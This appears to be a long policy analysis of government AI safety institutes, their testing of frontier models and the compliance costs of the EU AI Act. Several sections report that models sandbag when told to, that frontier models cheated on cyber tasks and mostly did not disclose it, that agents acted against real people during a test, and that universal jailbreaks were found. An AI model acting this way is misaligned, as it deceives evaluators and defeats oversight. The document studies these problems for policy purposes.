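Lutnick presented CAISI's evaluation as proof of American dominance and as a warning against relying on foreign AI. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party favours. This is legitimate to measure, but it was bound to make Chinese models look worse. A broader test of political bias might have included claims that other governments favour.

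CAISI later published a similar evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Since CAISI stopped publishing reports on model safety, it has become harder to tell whether the institute holds American models to the same standard. If the government doesn't publish unfavourable results about American models, the public record could be lopsided even if every number in the DeepSeek report is right.

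European readers should probably take the security findings seriously but give less weight to the conclusions about whom to buy from. A German manufacturer could run a DeepSeek model on its own computers, restrict what the agent may do and add a filter for planted instructions. It would then need to know how well that setup works, which a comparison of different countries' leading models does not measure. Another institute could reduce the doubt by repeating the tests on Chinese, American and European models and publishing all the results.

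An institute can help national industry by making measurements that buyers trust. It loses that trust if its job includes showing that domestic models are better than foreign ones. CAISI, the US institute, has a mandate to assess the international competition, which comes close to such a job even if its staff act with integrity.

The AI Office has no comparable task, although its innovation units promote AI in the same organisation that may investigate Mistral. Its conflict of interest is more serious in one respect, because the Commission can turn a finding into an order or a fine. It would help if the safety unit alone chose the tests and applied them equally to European and foreign models, and if the innovation units saw the results only when everyone else did. The innovation units could still advise on how to make information requests easier for small companies.

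### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules for general-purpose AI in nineteen countries and the EU. They count Britain, Japan, Canada and India among the "AI middle powers", which host no frontier developer but still matter as markets or rule-makers. Their sample also includes Brazil, Kenya, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China.

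Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They did not accept news reports or summaries as evidence. From each document they extracted provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models or verifying claims about them, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded a gap as a "confirmed absence" only after completing a predefined search, and they sent their results for each jurisdiction to an outside expert.

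Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 percent of all provisions were in binding law. The rest were in documents such as guidance and national strategies. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

This supports the complaint, made in the debate over European competitiveness, that the EU asks more of developers than comparable economies do. It also shows that governments can build testing bodies without imposing such a duty on developers, so the EU's stricter position comes from the AI Act and not from having institutes.

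The 22 percent figure comes from counting provisions, so a sentence in a guidance document can weigh as much as a section of a statute. The researchers also excluded voluntary commitments by industry and rules on defence and national security, which may be secret. Much of the British institute's work depends on security expertise and voluntary agreements, so the count will not capture its full influence. The evaluation finding is also narrow, because the researchers treat assessing risk and measuring what a model does as separate areas. A country may require risk assessment without requiring such measurement.

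Schwab and colleagues conclude that these governments mostly "build capacity to observe" models instead of imposing duties on the companies that make them. For most of them, this is a reasonable response to their limited power. The policy researcher Anton Leicht, whose criticism the paper discusses, thinks middle powers can do little to constrain frontier development and should concentrate on how people use AI at home. An institute can help with that even if no American developer obeys it, because a ministry or a hospital needs to know what a model can do before deciding how to use it.

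### The international network

Governments have tried to make up for their individual weakness by testing together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they had agreed on in Seoul, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name drops "safety", as Britain and the United States had already done with their own institutes, and describes the technical work that members with very different politics can still share.

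Its joint tests have mainly been experiments in testing methods. For the first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 to find out whether different institutes could get comparable results from the same model. This is difficult because institutes can correctly report different success rates for the same model if they allow different numbers of attempts. For example, if a model has a 20 percent chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, its expected success rate is 20 percent with one attempt but about 89 percent with ten attempts if any success counts (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89).

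A second exercise, coordinated by Singapore, tested models from Mistral and Google in ten languages, including Japanese, Malay, Swahili and Telugu. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and the participants found they still needed people to check an automated judge's grades. These results are directly useful to companies that serve customers in several languages, and a laboratory that tests only in English would miss them.

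In July 2025 the members moved on to testing AI agents. Singapore coordinated tests of whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, and Britain coordinated tests of their cyber skills. An agent can fail because it lacks the ability, because it refuses or because the testers' software breaks, so the institutes had to read records of what the agents did as well as count successes.

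So far, the exercises have not required any member to accept another's results, so a developer that cooperates with the British institute may still have to prepare a model again for CAISI.

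## The argument that institutes improve evaluation and oversight

Governments pay for AI safety institutes mainly because they expect them to improve the oversight of advanced AI. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Developers know more about their models than governments do.
2. Developers and private testers will not close that gap by themselves.
3. A state body can obtain the access and skill to close it.
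4. What the state body finds changes what developers or governments do.

There is good evidence that a well-funded institute can test models competently and that developers have fixed faults it found, but much less evidence about what happens when a developer would rather not fix a fault.

### What developers know and governments do not

Developers know more about their own models than officials do. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) indicates how much they normally keep private. For tests in 2025, OpenAI gave the British institute material that its public documents did not contain: unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users.

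Thurnherr (2025) warns in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that a company that loses trust in an institute may withhold information, especially if the institute cannot compel disclosure or does not know which information to request.

However, developers do not know everything about their models either. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how two weeks of work on the software and instructions surrounding one leading model raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, without any change to the model itself. A developer that tests a model with ordinary tools may therefore underestimate what it can do. Government testing can produce new knowledge, so the argument is somewhat stronger than the premise about secrecy suggests.

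### What private testers already provide

Private testing of frontier models is extensive. OpenAI reports that, in addition to the British institute's work, its biological safeguards underwent more than 5,000 hours of internal and external stress-testing in 2025. Anthropic pays members of the public for reporting flaws. It also lists the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) among the outside organisations that have tested its models, along with the British and American institutes.

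Private groups also develop methods that governments use. The British institute, for example, uses a method from METR to estimate how long a task a model can complete by itself. People without special access can contribute too. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI compiled the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview because sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the model's hacking skills.

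The main weakness of private testers is that they depend on the companies they test. Developers usually grant confidential access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence when such a test happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes the results.

One proposal sets out four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, described in the proposal as the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At the next level, they see more confidential information and examine more of the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Government testers face these limits too, because they usually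 see only what the developer has agreed to show them.

An institute's public funding and access to secret information give it some advantages over a private tester. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic credits government testers with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. These advantages matter most when testing for risks from biological weapons and attacks by foreign states. They matter less when testing whether a model can write software unsupervised, which METR can do at least as well.

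A government could hire private testers instead of building a large laboratory, but it would still need a few people who could choose the right tests and recognise a poor one. The premise that private testers will not close the gap therefore supports having some technical capacity inside government, but it does not by itself justify an institute as large as Britain's.

### What the British institute has measured

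The best evidence that a state body can acquire the necessary skill comes from Britain. The Trends Report draws on tests of more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. Unless the report states otherwise, testers repeated each task ten times per model to reduce the effect of chance.

For biology and chemistry, the institute used two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. It also gave them to people with relevant doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry. Models passed the human score in biology in 2024, and the best later exceeded it by about 60 percent, which means a score of roughly 61 percent.

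Answering questions is easier than doing laboratory work, so the institute also asked non-experts to write a plan for a difficult virology experiment, using either a frontier model or only the internet. The odds of writing a workable plan were 4.7 times as high with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, the success rate with the model would be about 54 percent, and plausibly anywhere from 41 to 66 percent.

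The results on hacking went out of date quickly. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9 percent of tasks suited to an apprentice, and by late 2025 they completed about half. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, the AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at such tasks.

The same model completed the attack on the simulated company network in three of ten attempts. This is less precise evidence, because it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The model also failed a second simulated attack, on an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the office computers before reaching the industrial equipment. The institute therefore did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

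This caution is one benefit of an outside test. Anthropic had described Mythos Preview as a major danger, and sceptics suspected that this was publicity. The institute confirmed that the model was better than its predecessors, but it also published limits that a company announcing a product has less reason to emphasise.

A later version of Mythos completed all the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year, and the next models exceeded that rate. An institute that tested models only once a year would often describe models that people no longer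 used.

### Models that cheat or recognise a test

In the worst case, a model that recognises a test would deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and its developer would release it without the safeguards it needs.

The Trends Report confirms that models can sandbag when told to. By late 2025, the institute had found no model that did so without being told to. It used two methods to look for sandbagging, one based on a model's answers and written reasoning and the other on signs of deception in its internal activity. Both were less accurate on a larger model doing a complicated task with software tools, so the absence of known cases is only moderately reassuring.

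Sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability during tests, would make a clean result much less informative. As a hypothetical example, suppose one model in five has a dangerous ability and a test detects it in 90 percent of those models, with no false alarms. A clean result then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20 percent to about 2 percent. If half the dangerous models sandbag, a clean result lowers it only to about 12 percent.

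Models can also cheat to get a better score. In results from July 2026, the British institute caught all five frontier models it studied cheating on cyber tasks, and only a minority disclosed it to the testers (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is at the intended task. It may also reveal a willingness to break rules, which is worth knowing in itself.

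These problems affect all testers, so they are not a reason to prefer private evaluators to an institute. They may strengthen the case for deep access, because a tester cannot examine a model's internal activity through an ordinary paid account. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve the problem.

For now, evaluations are better at revealing dangers than at ruling them out. If a model takes over a simulated network by the intended route, testers know it can do so, but if it fails, they know only that it did not succeed with the tools, time and instructions they gave it.

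### Access that others can withdraw

Britain's institute has had better access to American models than almost any other government body, but it lost some of that access in September 2026. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic bypassed the institute for the first time when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 early that month.

The White House then reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British testers until US authorities had tested them. Kelly reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The US government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

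The US government dropped the request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the institute would keep its access to models before release (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

Seventeen days can be long enough to miss an important release, since thorough tests take weeks. The episode also showed that a foreign institute needs the consent of both the developer and the developer's government. This matters for Germany and France, which have less experience than Britain in testing frontier models and are no closer to Washington than Britain is.

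Dependence on consent might also make an institute less critical. Wählisch points out that strong criticism of a developer could threaten future access. The developer can also cite a government test in its own publications without saying what the testers found, how it responded or whether the testers thought its response was good enough.

The British institute's publications do not settle whether this has happened. The Trends Report states that its testers found a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. But the report does not name the systems in its main comparison of safeguards, so a buyer cannot tell which developer had the weak ones. The institute says it wanted to show general trends, not rank developers. That is a reasonable purpose, but it is also convenient for an organisation that needs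 the developers' goodwill.

However, the institute has criticised particular products. It found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours. The Decoder reported that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. An institute concerned only with protecting its access would probably have kept this quiet. The institute may still have softened other findings, and outsiders have no good way to check.

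### What developers repaired

The clearest evidence that government tests have an effect comes from July 2025, when the American institute, CAISI, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

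CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections would prevent an attacker from exploiting the flaws. Its specialists then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, but it made this valuable discovery by attacking the version that OpenAI had already released. The case supports continued testing of products in use at least as much as it supports testing before launch.

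The British institute worked with OpenAI for longer. From May to August 2025 it repeatedly attacked the company's safeguards against biological misuse as OpenAI strengthened them, and it submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI changed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its filters. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried it.

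Anthropic also says that government testers found several ways around early versions of its "constitutional classifiers", which are filters that look for harmful requests and answers. The company patched these flaws. After one particularly sophisticated attack, it redesigned the structure of its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness. A company probably wouldn't do that much work merely to please a government.

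Both companies had an interest in presenting this collaboration favourably. So does NIST, the American agency that hosts CAISI, which confirms that the tests led to concrete security improvements. Flaws that a developer refused to repair would probably not appear in these accounts. Nobody can know, either, how many of the flaws the companies or their private testers would soon have found anyway. The speed of the repairs at least suggests that the developers considered the findings real and new.

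Other apparent successes are harder to credit to an institute. The Trends Report compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the later one's. But developers had added several layers of protection in the meantime, and government advice was only one possible reason they did so. The institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well its safeguards held (R² = 0.097), and it thinks safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

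### Findings that a developer can ignore

The 2025 repairs weaken the objection that companies can ignore an institute without legal powers. A company has good reason to fix a fault that lets criminals hijack its AI agent, even when nobody can punish the company for leaving it unfixed.

These reasons are weaker when a finding would cost the company a lot of money. If a test suggested postponing a profitable model by three months, the developer might decide that the testers were too cautious. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's account of the 2025 work describes a release delayed or cancelled because of a government test. Companies may have made such decisions privately, but supporters of institutes cannot use that possibility as evidence.

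An institute may also be unable to check whether a company has fixed the problems it finds. After the British institute reported its jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. OpenAI could therefore cite a government test and a repair, although no government had confirmed that the repair was adequate.

Findings can also help people other than the developer. After testing Mythos Preview, the British institute advised organisations to install security updates promptly, control who could enter their systems and keep proper logs. The advice was sensible but fairly standard, and there are no figures on how many organisations followed it. The case for early warning is strongest when the usual precautions are not enough to stop an attack, because banks and power companies could prepare a specific defence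 before criminals had the model.

It is also hard to show that test results have changed government policy. Concern about Mythos helped persuade Germany to found DE-AISI, but the model and Anthropic's warnings had attracted enormous attention. The British evaluation probably made those warnings more credible, though how much it influenced the German government is unknown.

### The risks of testing

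The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that tests can themselves cause harm. It describes how AI agents acted against real people and organisations during an evaluation in July 2026, though the institute found no resulting real-world harm. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and by 1 October had tightened its controls enough to resume most testing, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

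Moving the work to private companies would not remove this risk. OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular, a private firm that tests its models, had a comparable incident the same month. Developers have had such incidents too. Still, every additional organisation that tests dangerous abilities adds to the risk, so a new institute should be able to contain a model before it asks for one with the safeguards removed.

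### Harms that are already occurring

Another criticism is that institutes study the wrong systems. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue that governments have designed them to examine frontier models and possible catastrophes. They say that algorithms already affecting people's lives receive little scrutiny, and that the institutes have no tools for examining them.

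In their strongest example, a system in an unnamed Latin American country scored 3.9 million children for risk, using 280 pieces of information about each. Their organisation, Eticas, audited the system in 2019 and 2020 and found that in practice it mostly detected poverty, but the audit report was never published. Testing whether a frontier model can attack a company network would not have helped these children.

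Eticas earns its income from audits of this kind, but the example is no less troubling for that. The criticism goes too far in some respects, since CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent while people were using the product, and the British institute also studies how people rely on AI for emotional support. However, the criticism has become more accurate in Britain, which removed bias from its institute's agenda in 2025.

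Whether the narrow focus is a mistake depends on who else examines the systems an institute leaves out. Galdon Clavell and Magaard themselves note that richer countries have other layers of scrutiny. In the EU, the supervisory authorities can examine a hiring or welfare system under the AI Act. A German institute that studied only frontier models would leave a serious gap if the government then left those authorities short of staff, but otherwise it would just be specialising.

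### What the EU's legal powers add

Of the argument's premises, the EU's powers most strengthen the one about access. Once a model is on the EU market, a White House request would not give its developer a lawful reason to refuse an order for access. The AI Office also has less reason than the British institute to soften its criticism, because a company that dislikes the criticism cannot end the relationship.

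They also make findings more likely to have consequences. If the Office broke a model's safeguards, as the British institute broke GPT-5.5's, it could demand evidence about the final version. The Commission could order further changes if it found a serious risk. These powers would be most useful when a repair was expensive and the developer would otherwise do nothing.

The EU's advantage is much smaller before a model is released, because the developer or its government could still refuse to cooperate. The AI Security Institute said in October 2026 that risks were emerging earlier, during development. The AI Office's strongest powers may therefore apply only after some of these risks have emerged.

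The Office needs skilled testers to use its legal powers well. The American testers found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent because they understood both conventional hacking and the weaknesses specific to AI agents. If the Office cannot hire people with this expertise, it will not know how to test a model even if it orders full access.

By a crude comparison with the British institute, the 38 people in the AI Office's safety unit could test fewer than six systems a year, even if they did nothing else. The British institute tested more than 30 systems in about two years, or roughly 15 a year, and now has more than 100 technical staff. The Office's real number could be higher, because the British staff also do research and some tests are far quicker than others. But the Office's staff must also read risk reports, answer companies' questions and help with investigations.

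Legal powers also do not solve the problem of models that recognise a test. The Office can order access to a model's weights, which would let its testers look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. This gives them an advantage over ordinary customers, but the British results suggest that these methods become less reliable on larger models doing harder tasks.

The power to punish companies might even make some tests worse. In 2025, OpenAI's engineers met the British testers about once a week and built special versions of the product for them. Anthropic showed government testers its records of known weaknesses to guide their search. A company that expects a fine may provide everything the law requires, but through its lawyers and without volunteering where the testers should look. Europe has no experience that could settle this yet, because the Office had reported no compulsory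 evaluation by late November 2026.

One possible solution is to let DE-AISI and INESIA work with developers voluntarily and leave compulsory tests to the Office. The Office could also appoint specialists from the national institutes as outside experts when it needs them. That would ease its staff shortage, but a developer that had shown those specialists an unreleased model might be less willing to do so again.

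## The argument that institutes burden domestic developers

Testing a model takes up engineers' and lawyers' time and may delay a launch. Critics think a government that asks for testing weakens its own AI companies. Much of the cost is the same for any developer, so small companies spend a larger share of their revenue on it, and European developers are smaller than their American rivals. On this view, a European institute puts European developers further behind the companies they are trying to catch, which harms Europe more than the tests benefit it.

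Most critics have made this argument about the AI Act, and most of the published figures are about it too. Only some of those figures apply to an institute.

### Who objects, and to what

On 3 July 2025, more than 45 European companies and associations asked the European Commission for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral Ask EU to Delay Start of AI Act Rules* (2025). The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the investment firm General Catalyst, published their letter. The signatories complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations". They wanted the pause to include the duties on general-purpose models, which were due to start a month later even though the Code of Practice was not yet ready. They did not mention the AI Office or any institute.

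Before European company bosses called for a pause in implementing the AI Act, large American technology companies had done most of the lobbying against it (heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*). The Commission at first refused a general grace period (Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*), and the duties on general-purpose models began on time. A year later, the Digital Omnibus gave companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk systems such as hiring software.

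The changes did not satisfy many critics. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls them more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels has only gained time. Politico interviewed 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies about the EU's wider simplification drive, and many found it too slow and too complicated (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). Martynas Barysas of BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, said the effort was "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks.

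The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, attacked the institutes themselves. In 2024, a month after the British and American institutes announced a partnership, it called the partnership a disguised attempt by governments to police the output and behaviour of AI. It also argued that the AI Act would hold back open-source developers, and quoted a warning from Mistral that the Act "could kill our company". It gave no figure for what an institute's tests cost a developer. Its complaint about open-source models is only partly right, because the Act exempts many such models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk.

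### What testing costs

The best-known low estimate comes from Claudia Wilson's *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (2024). Wilson was then at the Center for AI Policy, an American group that wanted Congress to make safety testing compulsory. The paper estimates that a high-quality set of pre-deployment tests costs about $235,000, which is 0.12 percent of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini and 0.3 percent of the $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. It concludes that testing is too cheap to slow innovation, even if this rough calculation is off by a significant factor.

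The computing for automated tests costs very little. *Risky-Bench* (2026) gives a total of roughly $1,500 in model fees for running about 1,000 tasks on each of seven AI agents. *SecProbe* (2026) budgets about $5,000, or about 79 cents an attempt, for nine models to try 353 security tasks once with each of two sets of agent software. At that rate, running every task ten times, as the British institute usually does, would cost about $5,600 per model. These sums exclude pay for the people who design the tests and study the results.

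Staff time costs much more, as The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) shows. The think tank wanted stricter rules for general-purpose models, so it had a reason to find the costs low. But it deliberately made some pessimistic assumptions. It estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the most demanding version then under negotiation, and assumed a developer would need five extra people for at least three months at San Francisco salaries.

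For a model trained with 10^24 operations, those five people would cost €362,500. An outside evaluation would add about €101,000, and documents and quality management another €360,000, for a total of about €824,000, or 1.34 percent of the investment in the model. For a model trained with a hundred times as many operations, the total would be higher, at about €1.4 million, but would make up a smaller share of the investment, at 0.07 percent.

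The Future Society's own figures support the critics' argument about fixed costs, although it called these costs negligible. Between the smaller and the larger model, investment grows about 33-fold, while compliance costs grow only 1.7-fold.

The percentages also depend heavily on what counts as the cost of a model. The Future Society's figure of €457 million for GPT-4 includes the purchase of all the chips and other hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites an estimate of $41 million for the training run alone. If a euro is worth about a dollar, compliance costs of €1 million are 0.2 percent of the first figure and 2.4 percent of the second. The higher percentage is more relevant to a start-up that rents its chips, because it doesn't buy the hardware.

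A developer would owe most of this money under the law even if Europe had no AI safety institute. The part closest to an institute's work is the outside evaluation, which The Future Society estimates at €101,000 to €410,000, depending on the size of the model. That estimate assumes the developer pays the evaluators. Taxpayers pay an institute's staff, so the developer pays only for the time its own employees spend helping them. However, models can now carry out much longer tasks than in 2023, so testing them properly has probably become more expensive.

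Other estimates are much higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17 percent to development costs. In *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, the Korean journalist 송 (2026) reports an estimate of €29,300 a year for each high-risk system. The main duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

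Such figures were disputed in 2021, when researchers who had estimated the Act's costs for the Commission objected that another think tank's paper had recombined their numbers in a misleading way (CEPS (2021)). They pointed out, for instance, that only providers of high-risk systems need a quality management system. At roughly €330,000, that system is one of the largest items in the high estimates. An institute that tests frontier models does not make a company need such a system.

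### A worked example

Suppose three developers each spend $235,000 on having a model tested. The large one has spent $1 billion on its training run, the medium one $100 million, and the small one $14 million. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives a cost of about $100 million for a run of 10^26 operations, and $14 million is roughly the cost of renting enough chips to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. The yearly revenues in the table are invented.

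| Developer | Training run | Test as a share of the training run | Assumed yearly revenue from the model | Four weeks of that revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $1 billion | 0.02% | $5 billion | $385 million |
| Medium | $100 million | 0.24% | $200 million | $15 million |
| Small | $14 million | 1.7% | $20 million | $1.5 million |

The test burdens the small developer about 70 times as heavily as the large one. Still, $235,000 is only about half a year's pay for the best-paid safety researcher in The Future Society's calculation, and a company that can raise $14 million for computing can probably raise another $235,000.

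A four-week delay costs far more than the test itself. At these revenues, a delay of about 25 minutes loses the large developer as much as it spent on the whole test, and the small developer reaches that point in a little over four days. The last column assumes that the lost sales are never recovered, because a rival's newer model will make the developer's model obsolete on the same date even if the developer launches late.

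That is close to the worst case, because many customers will keep paying for the previous model and some will buy the new one a month later. If three quarters of the revenue arrives anyway, the small developer loses about $385,000, which is still more than it spent on the test. Critics who worry about delay therefore have a better case than those who worry about the price of testing.

Unlike the fixed cost, the four-week delay costs all three developers the same share of annual revenue, 7.7 percent. A start-up with only six months of cash left would find this loss much harder to survive than Google would, but the loss does not by itself favour large companies.

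Four weeks is also a high estimate of the delay an institute would cause. The first two rounds of the British institute's tests take two to four weeks in total, and a developer can do its own safety checks and prepare the launch while they run. If its own checks would have taken three weeks anyway, a four-week test delays the launch by only one week. A developer can also release the model before a non-regulatory institute has finished, and the AI Act does not require the AI Office's approval before a launch. The argument about delay would apply much better to a licensing system, under which no developer could release a frontier model without official approval.

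### Late releases in Europe

Several American AI products reached Europe late, mainly because of other laws. Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but launched it in the EU only in July, after the Irish data protection authority asked for more information about privacy. In June 2024 Meta postponed the European launch of its AI assistant because the same authority objected to its plan to train models on users' public posts. A limited version followed in March 2025.

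In 2024 Apple said it would withhold its new AI features from EU users because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to work with competitors' products. The features reached European iPhones the following spring.

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models cannot have directly delayed any of these launches, because they did not apply until August 2025. The AI Office could not order a test until August 2026. Companies may have been more cautious because they knew the Act was coming, but they and the authorities cited privacy and competition as the reasons for the delays. These cases cannot show whether the Act has delayed any launches since August 2025.

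Late releases of American products also don't show harm to European developers, because they mostly hurt deployers and consumers. When an American assistant arrives nine months late, European users have to do without it, while a company like Mistral has nine months to win them over.

### Trade secrets

A developer may also fear that its secrets will leak, because audits as deep as those Brundage and colleagues propose would give auditors access to much of its confidential information. A leak could hurt a small developer more than a large one if the small developer's whole advantage depends on one training technique.

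The risk depends on what the testers need to see. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave Mistral zero points for disclosing how it acquires data, and quoted its policy of keeping datasets and "training logic" proprietary. But a tester can find out whether a model helps with a cyberattack without knowing how Mistral trained it. An institute can also download the models whose weights Mistral publishes and test them after release without confidential access. The AI Act requires a public summary of the training data, but that duty is separate from an institute's tests.

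Testing before release is riskier, since it reveals at least what a company is about to launch and how good it is. Testers may also later take a job with a rival. An institute could make them wait a year first, but European institutes already struggle to hire specialists, and such a rule would put off some good candidates.

### Uncertainty

Companies find it harder to plan for an unfinished rule than for a known cost. The signatories of the 2025 letter had a fair complaint about this, because the Code of Practice appeared less than a month before the duties it was meant to explain took effect. The later postponement of the high-risk duties gave companies more time, but it may also have put those that had already hired people to meet the original deadline at a disadvantage.

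Some of the uncertainty comes from having many authorities. The European Commission says the Digital Omnibus reduces this uncertainty by giving the AI Office more of the oversight of AI systems built on general-purpose models. Developers covered by this rule deal with fewer authorities.

An institute can add uncertainty of its own, separate from any caused by the AI Act or the Omnibus. If DE-AISI's unsettled remit grows to include commercial products, a German company that sells hiring software might face an unexpected test. The German government could remove most of this uncertainty simply by publishing which kinds of model the institute will test and how much notice it will give.

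### Which European developers are in scope

Mistral is the only EU company with models on Epoch AI's list of those trained with at least 10^25 operations. The list runs to about the middle of 2025 and has 33 models, including Mistral Large, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and Mistral Large 2, at 2.1 × 10^25.

Epoch AI marks both estimates as low-precision. It inferred the figure for Mistral Large 2 partly from the model's benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models whose computation was known. If the estimate is too high by that factor, even Mistral Large 2 falls just below the threshold. However, Epoch AI also had some information about the computers Mistral used, which should make the estimate somewhat more accurate than one based on benchmark scores alone.

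The successor, Mistral Large 3, came out in December 2025. It has 675 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but Liesenfeld (2025) criticised Mistral for keeping the training data secret. Without knowing the amount of data, outsiders can only guess at the computation. A common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each fragment of text, and D is the number of fragments it learns from. If a model used all 675 billion parameters every time, about 2.5 trillion fragments would be enough to reach 10^25 operations. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters at once. If the number were 40 billion, reaching the threshold would take about 42 trillion fragments. Mistral knows the real figures, of course, and must notify the Commission if the model is over the threshold.

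Most of the companies that signed the 2025 letter are far from training a model with more than 10^25 operations. Black Forest Labs, a German signatory, makes image generators, and Epoch AI did not identify any image generator above that level. Other signatories include Lufthansa, the sugar producer Südzucker and the puzzle maker Ravensburger. The AI Act may well cause these companies trouble as users of AI, but an institute that tests frontier models has no reason to contact them.

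More developers will come into scope, because computing is becoming cheaper while the threshold stays the same. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Some of those will probably come from European companies much smaller than Mistral is today. The EU could raise the threshold to exclude these companies, but it would then also miss some models that are dangerous for their size.

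### Whether foreign rivals escape the cost

RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* explains that the AI Act's duties also apply to foreign companies that want to operate in the EU market. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, 31 come from companies outside the EU. Google and OpenAI must evaluate their models just as Mistral must, so in Europe domestic developers have no more duties than their foreign rivals.

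European developers may still find the duties harder to bear than their foreign competitors do. Mistral has less revenue to pay for compliance, although the Code of Practice offers some relief to small and medium-sized companies. Mistral also depends more on Europe. If European rules ever cost an American developer more than it earned there, it could leave and keep the rest of its business, whereas Mistral would lose its home market. The Commission may also struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese developer that publishes its weights online and has no office in the EU.

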